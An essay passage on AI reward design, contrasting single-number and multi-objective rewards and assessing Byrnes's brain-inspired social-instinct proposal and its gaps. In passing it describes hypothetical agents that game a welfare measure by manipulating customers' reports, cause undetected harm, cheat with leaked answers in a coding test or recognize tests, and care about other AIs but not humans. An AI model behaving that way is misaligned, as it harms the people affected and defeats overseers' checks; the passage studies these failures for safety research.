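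Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that an agent should keep its objectives separate rather than add them into a single total, partly for safety. In a single total, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another, just as in the reward functions for self-driving cars the rest of a trip could make up for a crash. An agent with separate objectives can reject any plan that harms people before it compares the remaining plans.

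Keeping the objectives separate also makes the designers' priorities easier to see. But it doesn't help if the measure of people's welfare is wrong. An agent that can get a company's customers to report higher welfare will satisfy the rule without improving their lives. The agent is also still penalized only for harm that is detected, because hidden harm lowers neither a separate welfare score nor a combined total.

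People are the main counterexample to the claim that an agent guided by a single number can never be safe. According to Byrnes, the human brain judges a plan by something close to one number, how good or bad the plan seems, and many people are kind. But people are bad at maximizing, and they live among others with similar abilities who can stop them. Their example shows that such a system can produce kindness at a human level of ability, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that searches more thoroughly for high-scoring plans and has fewer equals.

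### What is missing

Byrnes has diagrams of a circuit but no working program. The May 2026 version of his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is still called a sketch. In the *6 reasons* essay, he writes that nobody knows how to give an AGI the wish for approval, and that the details of how it works in people are still unclear. An AGI also wouldn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, among other people, so even an exact copy of the circuit might produce something different. Companies might also leave the circuit out if it made their products less competitive.

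The idea is also untested. A commenter suggested starting with small models of cheating, such as a programming agent that sometimes sees the answers it is supposed to work out. Researchers could penalize whatever internal activity initially accompanies misuse of that information, then map which reward settings quickly lead to misbehaviour, delay it or prevent it. This would take few resources and could reveal an early failure, but success in a toy environment would be weak evidence about how an agent that could recognize the test would behave.

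Even with the right kind of reward function, someone would have to set the strength of each drive. Byrnes thinks that people in whom almost any drive is extremely strong or extremely weak tend to have serious psychological problems, and he doesn't know how to find good settings without trial and error. Settings that work in a test environment might not work in the real world.

One of Byrnes's own examples of such a failure is an AGI that feels compassion for other AIs and is indifferent to humans. Human sympathy starts from faces, voices and touch, but an AGI might spend most of its time exchanging messages with copies of itself, so a programmer would have to choose which signals indicate a person. A detector for human faces would also respond to photographs and dolls, and would miss someone who was only typing. People can also misdirect their sympathy toward machines. Byrnes gives the example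 of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. If an AGI's sympathy develops through contact with other AIs, it could be misdirected too, and may never extend to people.
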